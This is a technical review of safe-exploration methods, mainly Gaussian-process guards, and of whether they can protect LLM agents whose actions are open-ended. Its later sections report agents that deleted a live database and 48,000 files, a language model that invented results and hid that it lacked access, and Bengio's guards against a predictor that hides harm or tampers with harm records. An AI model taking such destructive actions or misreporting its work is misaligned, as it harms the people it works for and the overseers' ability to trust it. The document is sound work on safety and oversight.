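An algorithm that tolerates failures found a similar setting in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. This may be the better choice for a sturdy laboratory pendulum, but a fragile robot might not survive the first failure. GoSafeOpt, a successor to the safe method, extends it to systems with more state variables, such as a robot arm.

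### Patients and cars

The review lists 17 medical studies, most of them on exoskeletons, artificial limbs and other assistive devices, but none of the 17 is among its 16 papers on safe exploration. The clinical evidence therefore comes largely from work outside the review, such as StageOpt's ten weeks of trials with one tetraplegic patient.

One of the five automotive studies used safe exploration. In that 2019 study, Wischnewski and colleagues tuned the controller of an autonomous race car and reported safety violations caused by the wrong choice of kernel parameters. A more recent study, mentioned separately in the review, tuned a car's steering controller with LoSBO, a method whose safety does not depend on the kernel parameters.

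According to the review, an important next step is to show, on a machine outside the laboratory, how designers can determine β and the kernel parameters before learning starts.

### What the successes have in common

| Machine | Settings | Trials | Safety limit | Violations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, one-metre move | 2 | 30 | Minimum flight score | None | Faster, smoother move |
| X-ray laser (2019) | Up to 40 | 600 in one run | Minimum pulse energy | None reported | More energy than the operators' setting |
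| Proton accelerator, full beam | 16 | 110 in the run that failed | 224 signals | One shutdown in three runs | Losses no higher than operators achieve |
| Pendulum with GoSafe | 2 | More than 120 | Both angles below 90 degrees | None | Slightly better than SafeOpt |

In all four cases, sensors measured the quantity that defined safety, and engineers could supply a setting that already worked. Three of the machines could also return to a known setting after a bad reading, and the fourth had a backup controller. The accelerator also had its own safety system, which shut down the beam when the algorithm made a mistake.

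The drone and the pendulum had only two settings each. The accelerators had more, but the search started from a working configuration and stayed mostly near the best one found so far. None of these results shows that an agent can safely explore all of a space with dozens of dimensions.

### Thousands of measurements

The time to compute an exact posterior grows with the cube of the number of measurements, $n$, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. Updating the previous matrix inverse reduces the time per step to the order of $n^2$. Even so, Kirschner and colleagues put the practical limit at about 1,000 to 2,000 measurements.

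Few people would make that many test flights to tune a controller. But an agent that learns a dynamics model gets a measurement at every time step. The race car in the SBSRL experiment runs at 60 steps per second, so it collects 2,000 measurements in 33 seconds. A Gaussian process trained on all 5 million steps of ActSafe's camera tasks would need about 200 terabytes for its covariance matrix alone.

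Sparse approximations summarise the data with a smaller number $m$ of representative points, which reduces the computation from $n^3$ to about $nm^2$. With 100,000 measurements and 500 points, this is a 40,000-fold reduction. However, the formulas for β apply to the exact posterior, and an approximation can make the interval far too narrow.

In the worked example, suppose the agent has measured 1 at action 0 and uses action 0 as its only representative point. The simplest sparse method assumes that the function is a single bump centred there, $f(x) = w\,e^{-x^2/2}$, with an unknown height $w$. The measurement determines $w$ almost exactly, so at action 2 the posterior standard deviation is 0.013 instead of 0.991, while the mean is still 0.134. With β = 2, the agent would certify every action as safe after one measurement. Better sparse methods add back the variance that the bump leaves out,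 which restores the exact answer in this example. In general, their posteriors still differ from the exact one, so a safety proof has to allow for the difference.

Random features approximate the kernel with $D$ waves of random frequency and phase:

$$k(x,x') \approx \frac{2\sigma_f^2}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\cos(\omega_j^\top x+b_j)\cos(\omega_j^\top x'+b_j).$$

The agent then has to learn only $D$ weights, and the work grows in proportion to $n$. The error in the kernel shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$, so with 1,000 waves it is around 3 per cent of the signal variance. But the waves do not fade with distance, so once the agent has enough measurements from one region to determine the weights, the model's predicted uncertainty is low everywhere, including in regions the agent has never visited. The true safety function is also unlikely to be an exact sum of these particular waves, so the original guarantee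 applies only with an allowance for the error.

Computing the exact posterior from only some of the data is safer. If the data are chosen without regard to the measured values, the interval remains valid but is wider than necessary. Kirschner and colleagues suggest a fixed-size buffer for LineBO.

CoLSafe, the algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements:

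$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}.$$

This needs no matrix inverse, so the work for one prediction is proportional to $n$. CoLSafe again requires designers to know a Lipschitz constant in advance. The paper tests both CoLSafe and SafeOpt on tuning the controller of a seven-jointed robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

### When distance is a poor guide

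Faster computation does not reduce the number of measurements an agent needs. In the worked example, one measurement was enough to certify every action within 0.46 of the measured action. If an action consists of several numbers, the certified region is a ball with the same radius. When each number can range from −2 to 2, this ball covers 23 per cent of the possible actions if there is one number, 4 per cent if there are two, and about one part in 84,000 if there are six.

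Distance also becomes less informative as actions include more numbers. If each action consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between two randomly chosen actions is typically 0.52, give or take 0.25, so some actions are clearly more similar than others. With 100 numbers per action, the distance is about 4.1, give or take 0.24, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. A squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 then gives nearly every pair a correlation close to zero, and the agent can infer almost nothing about one action from another. A length scale of 4 gives nearly every pair a correlation of about 0.6, which is a strong assumption to make about an unknown function.

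Camera images have an additional problem, because the distance between two images may have little to do with safety. In a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, slightly stronger light that brightens every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 6.4 from the original. A dark obstacle that covers 5 by 5 pixels and changes each by 0.8 moves it only 4. The kernel therefore treats the image with the obstacle as more similar to the original than the brighter image of the same empty scene.

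Designers can train a neural network $\phi$ to turn each image into a few numerical features and apply the kernel to those: $k(\phi(x),\phi(x'))$. If the features capture the position of the obstacle and ignore the light, similarity becomes meaningful again. But the safety guarantee now depends on the network. If it gives the same features to an empty road and a road with a small obstacle, the model must predict the same safety value for both, and measurements on the empty road narrow the interval for the road with the obstacle. The posterior standard deviation does not account for uncertainty in the features, and the usual proofs do not cover an agent that keeps changing the kernel as it learns.

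### Ensembles of neural networks

A neural network learns its own features, and the cost of one pass through the data grows only in proportion to their amount. This is why the versions of ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL for large tasks use ensembles and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree:

$$\hat\sigma(s,a)^2 = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big)^2.$$

Here $f_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Training pushes all the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but they can give different answers where data are scarce because each starts from different random weights.

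However, the networks in an ensemble do not necessarily disagree far from the data. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel returns to its prior uncertainty there, but an ensemble has no explicit prior to return to. Its networks also share the same structure and training data, so they often make the same mistake. For example, if a car has only driven at up to 5 metres per second, where its tyres gripped well, five networks may all predict good grip at 8 metres per second, even though the tyres begin to slide at that speed. The disagreement is then close to zero, so a penalty based on it will not stop the agent from driving that fast.

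A small ensemble is unreliable even if its members differ. If the true outcome and five predictions were independent draws from the same distribution, the outcome would be worse than all five predictions one time in six. A standard deviation calculated from five values is typically off by about a third. Vignola and colleagues found a wider safety margin with larger ensembles, which suggests that small ones miss some plausible dynamics.

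Safe runs on real race cars show that disagreement within an ensemble can be a useful warning on a particular task, but they do not establish a value of β that is valid for other tasks. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also describes networks that keep a probability distribution over their last-layer weights as promising, but calls for broader tests of which model works best for controller tuning and robot learning.

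### Correcting the intervals with held-out data

Conformal prediction can correct the intervals of any model, including an ensemble. The designers set aside $n$ measurements that they did not use to train the model and calculate a score for each:

$$r_i = \frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\hat\sigma(x_i)}.$$

The designers sort the scores and use the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as β. With 99 held-out measurements and $\delta = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. The interval then contains a new measurement with probability at least 95 per cent, because the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. This guarantee doesn't require a limit on the norm, a correct kernel or Gaussian noise. However, the designers have to hold out at least 99 measurements for a failure probability of 1 in 100, and at least 9,999 for 1 in 10,000.

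The old and new measurements must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Measurements from randomly chosen flights under unchanged conditions meet this requirement. A safe learner usually violates it because it selects new actions at the edge of the region covered by its data, while its held-out measurements come from farther inside that region.

In the earlier example, the model's length scale of 4 was too long, and the true function fell steeply. If all the held-out measurements come from actions between −0.2 and 0.2, the model looks fairly accurate, and the procedure might give β = 3. At action 1, the model predicts 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the lower bound is about 0.17. The agent certifies the action as safe, although its true value is −0.73. If the designers know how the choice of actions has shifted, they can give more weight to held-out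 measurements from actions similar to the new ones, but this does not help with an action unlike any they have measured.

Another version updates β during the run. It raises β by $\eta(1-\delta)$ whenever a measurement falls outside its interval and lowers β by $\eta\delta$ otherwise, where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. As long as the scores stay bounded, the share of misses approaches $\delta$ over time, even if the agent chooses its own actions. But β rises only after a miss, and $\delta = 0.01$ still allows about ten misses per thousand trials. Any of these could be an unsafe action, so the method suits machines that can survive an occasional failure.

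## Can the approach guard AI agents whose actions are open-ended?

The drones, accelerators and race cars described so far act by choosing numbers, such as a controller setting or a steering angle. Agents built on large language models write code, operate software and advise people, so their actions are pieces of text. Some have done serious damage. Mallett (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Antipov (2026) describes another in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data.

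A guard could prevent accidents by predicting the outcome of each command an AI agent issues and blocking any command whose worst case is unacceptable. To build one from a Gaussian process, designers need a distance measure under which nearby actions have similar outcomes, a safety value that the agent can measure after acting, an initial set of actions known to be safe, and warning signs that appear in the safety value before it crosses the safety threshold.

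### One database command

Suppose an agent looks after a shop's database, where a table holds 50,000 orders numbered from 1. It deletes order 100 with this command:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 100`

The command would delete 49,900 orders, almost the whole table, if it had `>` in place of `=`. The two commands differ by one character, so a kernel that compares text might give them a correlation of 0.99. With the parameters of the worked example, a safety value of 1 for the first command gives the second a posterior mean of 0.98 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.17. The lower bound is 0.64, far above the threshold of 0, so the agent certifies the second command.

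A shorter length scale would lower the correlation between the two commands, but also between similar harmless ones. In the worked example, the agent can certify an action only if its correlation with the measured one is at least 0.90. If changing a single character lowers the correlation below that, the agent can't use the result of deleting order 100 to certify deleting order 101.

The text of a command also leaves out where it will run. The same deletion can be harmless on a test database and disastrous on the live one, so a safe and an unsafe action can be at distance zero when only their text is compared. File systems can cause similar problems. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, an agent mishandled a type of folder that is a link to another folder.

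Designers can compare commands using better features, such as the number of rows affected, whether the database is live and the age of the last backup. A database can count the matching rows before it deletes any, and this count differs greatly between the two commands. But most of the protection then comes from the count, since a fixed rule that requires a person's approval to delete more than 100 rows would stop the second command without any Gaussian process.

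Measuring the safety value is even harder. A rover can measure the slope it has just climbed, but when an agent deletes database rows, the number of rows is a poor measure of harm. Losing one order can matter much more than losing 50,000 expired log entries. The harm may also appear only weeks later, when an accountant looks for the order. When an agent gives advice, nobody observes what would have happened if the person had ignored it.

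Definitions of harm also differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a causal definition, in which a decision harms a person if it causes the harm, from a counterfactual one, in which it harms her if she would have been better off without it. If an agent deletes a file that a failing disk would have destroyed an hour later, the agent harms the owner under the causal definition but arguably not under the counterfactual one.

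A safe seed is easier to find, because commands that only read data change nothing, although they can still expose private information. Expanding from this seed is difficult because even a thousand successful reads provide almost no evidence about whether the first deletion will be safe. SafeOpt is also designed for a fixed safety function, but a command that was safe yesterday may be unsafe today because the data have changed.

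Finally, a mistaken deletion comes without warning. A rover can measure a slope of 20 degrees before it meets one of 30, but a database works normally until the wrong command runs. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the 48,000-file deletion allegedly took 103 seconds, which would have left a person little time to step in.

Being able to recover from an action can partly make up for the lack of warning. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the safe set from reachability analysis to AI agents. A situation is in this set if some policy can avoid failure from then on. For example, if an agent deletes rows inside a transaction, the database can undo the deletion until the agent confirms it, but an agent can't take back an email that sent the customer list to a stranger. Someone still has to define what counts as failure, which again requires a safety function.

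### Settings and rate limits

The requirements fit much better when the agent's action is a number. Suppose an agent chooses how many requests per second to send to a server, and the safety value is how far the response time is below a limit. Similar rates usually give similar response times, and the agent can measure the result within seconds. A very low rate is a safe seed, and a server usually slows down before it fails. But in the simplest queueing model, the response time doubles when the load rises from 80 to 90 per cent of capacity and doubles again at 95 per cent, so a single length scale fitted to light traffic is too long near the limit.

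Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, applied the approach to the settings of live databases. Existing tuners had recommended settings worse than the default 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and had hung the system twice by assigning more memory than the machine had. Their tuner, OnlineTune, starts from the default settings as its safe seed and uses their performance as the threshold. It tries only settings whose lower bound on predicted performance meets that threshold. It also applies rules from database experts, which suggests that a lower bound alone is not enough on a live system. OnlineTune made 91.0 to 99.5 per cent fewer unsafe recommendations than earlier methods and improved cumulative performance by 14.4 to 165.3 per cent. *DOT* (2026) still uses Gaussian processes to tune database settings.

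A language model can propose such numbers while separate software enforces the limits. *AgentAM* (2026) does this for a 3D-printing process that melts powder with a laser. Its software forces every input into the permitted range and removes candidates with predicted defects before ranking the rest. Without access to the numerical process model, the same language model invented results or wrote unusable tool calls in 80 per cent of runs and never disclosed that it lacked access. The numerical checks apply to every call, but a further check for unsupported written answers caught at most 62 per cent of them under neutral prompts.

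### Bounding harm across theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general guard that doesn't need a measure of distance between actions. The guard uses many theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the agent's observations. Given data $D$, the posterior probability of a theory $\tau$ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to $D$. Each theory also gives a probability of harm, $H=1$, if the agent takes a proposed action in context $x$. The guard relies on the theory that gives the highest probability of harm among those still plausible given $D$.

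The first version of the bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a countable list of distinct theories, in which the true theory $\tau^*$ has a prior probability above zero. After enough observations,

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D) \le P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D),$$

where $\tilde\tau$ is the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem gives no number for "enough", and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

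The second version drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the total probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and in every context,

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D).$$

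The proof reuses the gambler argument for confidence intervals. Here, the gambler's fortune is one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. The true theory keeps enough probability to stay on the list unless this fortune grows by a factor of $1/\delta$.

Suppose an agent is about to run a clean-up command and has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
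|---|---|---|
| This is the test database | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| This is the live database, with a full backup | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| This is the live database, with an incomplete backup | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is 0.021, so a guard that uses the average and permits risks up to 0.05 would let the command run. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the worst-case guard keeps all three theories and blocks the command because the highest probability of harm among them is 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it drops the third theory and permits the command.

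The method corresponds closely to a Gaussian process lower bound:

| | Gaussian process | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The safety function | The true theory |
| What counts as plausible | Values within β standard deviations of the mean | Theories with a share of at least α |
| When the agent may act | Lowest plausible value is at least $h$ | Highest plausible harm probability is within a limit |
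| What links different actions | The kernel | Each theory's own predictions |
| What designers must know | A limit $B$ on the norm | A lower limit on the true theory's prior probability |
| What the guarantee covers | The safety value of every action | The probability of harm from every action |

The link between actions is the main advantage, because a theory that includes the rules of the database language predicts very different results for `=` and `>`. The guarantee is weaker in that it permits a small risk at each step. If the true risk is 0.1 per step, the chance of harm over 25 steps is about 93 per cent. The guard also has no counterpart to expanders, so it does not guide the agent towards safe actions that could rule out a theory that predicts harm.

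### How cautious the guarantee is

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated device with ten possible actions. Ten hidden bits determined the average reward of each action, so there were 1,024 theories. The device exploded if a reward was too high, so an agent that sought reward tended to choose dangerous actions. Over 10,000 episodes, the guard blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was very small, which kept explosions rare. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that averages over the theories.

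Each theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so a guarantee with $\delta = 0.01$ requires $\alpha$ below 0.00001. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. This is the same dilemma as choosing β for SafeOpt, and it gets worse with richer theories. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit in a theory's description. If the true theory takes 100 bits, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-32}$ for the same $\delta$, and nearly every alarming theory that the data have not refuted stays on the list.

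Excessive caution is the first of six open problems in the 2024 paper. The others are estimating the posterior efficiently, finding the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly, working with partial theories, turning a verbal description of harm into something with a probability, and allowing for errors in the neural networks that would approximate these calculations, which an agent might learn to exploit. Bengio considers a missing theory the most dangerous error. A network that gives a plausible theory almost no probability will not sample it, so the omission will go unnoticed. He proposes that the system at least consider every theory people have already written down.

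The record of harm can also be wrong. A theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the record. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guard keeps both theories, so it can block the first act of tampering if tampering is harmful under the theory of actual harm.

### The 2026 version

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for a pessimistic theory with a single predictor trained to approximate the posterior. The guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. If the same rule applied to the clean-up command, and the risk without the command were 0.001, running it would raise the log-odds by 3.1. Because the rule averages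 over theories instead of using the worst case, its caution has to come from the threshold.

The main theorem concerns a different danger, a predictor that systematically hides harm. The probability that training produces such a predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice. The argument that the share is tiny assumes that the harm requires many coordinated errors. In an illustration with a mental-health chatbot, 10,000 independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each would all occur with probability $10^{-20000}$.

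An agent can wipe a database with a single error. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so it would not cover an agent that misjudged which database it was using. The paper leaves empirical tests of the design to future work.

### Gaussian processes on text

A Gaussian process can take text as input once a neural network has converted the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict where a language model will fail before testing it. The method looks for prompts whose upper bound on the failure score exceeds a threshold, so it seeks out failures that a guard would avoid.

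On a reasoning task, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48 per cent of the questions the method chose from existing collections, compared with 17 per cent of those chosen at random. On school mathematics, the figures were 30 and 7 per cent. When another model wrote new reasoning questions, Gemini failed 40 per cent of those from the best guided version, 26 per cent from the worst guided version, and 30 per cent of those written without guidance.

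The researchers also estimated overall failure rates on benchmarks without earlier results, using 1 per cent of the questions. The version with unmodified embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks. But on DICES, a set of conversations with human safety ratings, its error was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for random sampling.

These results show that embeddings carry useful information about failures. But false alarms matter little in testing, whereas a guard must not miss real failures, and a high hit rate does not show how many failures the model rated as safe. *AutoODD* (2025) also uses Gaussian processes on prompt embeddings to look for failures. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) comes closer to judging an action in advance, since its Gaussian process estimates the score of a piece of code before the code runs, but that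 score measures quality rather than harm.

All of these methods depend on the embedding. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) explains that a Gaussian process on fixed, general-purpose embeddings can perform poorly when those embeddings do not reflect chemical similarity. Training the embedding together with the kernel can help, but it weakens the safety guarantee, as it does with camera images.

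A simpler approach is to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activity. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), such classifiers detected harmful content with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99, 83 and 84 per cent on three benchmarks. However, they give yes-or-no labels rather than a graded risk. They also don't predict an action's consequences, so they may miss the command that deletes 49,900 orders, which contains no harmful language.

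### Is the missing part uncertainty or a definition of harm?

Bengio argues that people cannot risk an AI that makes confidently wrong predictions about harm. The destruction of the live database supports this view. Hardly anyone would dispute that it was harmful, and an agent that had given even a 2 per cent probability to being on the live system could have stopped to check. Agents can also use statistical models well. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), an agent with such a model searched unknown functions much better than one without, and agents without one sometimes built a Gaussian process themselves.

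The opposing view is that a regression model can only predict a quantity that someone has defined and measured. The papers proposing guards largely accept this. The 2024 paper leaves the process that generates data about harm to future work. The 2026 paper says that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, but argues that the guard can work with an imperfect definition because nobody trains the predictor to satisfy it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates limits on a model's probability of producing harmful output, but it also takes the judge of harm as given.

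The objection is strongest for agents that advise people, where even observers who know the outcome may disagree about whether the advice did harm. It is weaker for database commands, because their worst outcomes are obvious, but simpler protection also works for them. Antipov warns about the consequences of unlimited permissions, and an agent without permission to delete live data cannot wipe the database, however badly it predicts the outcome.
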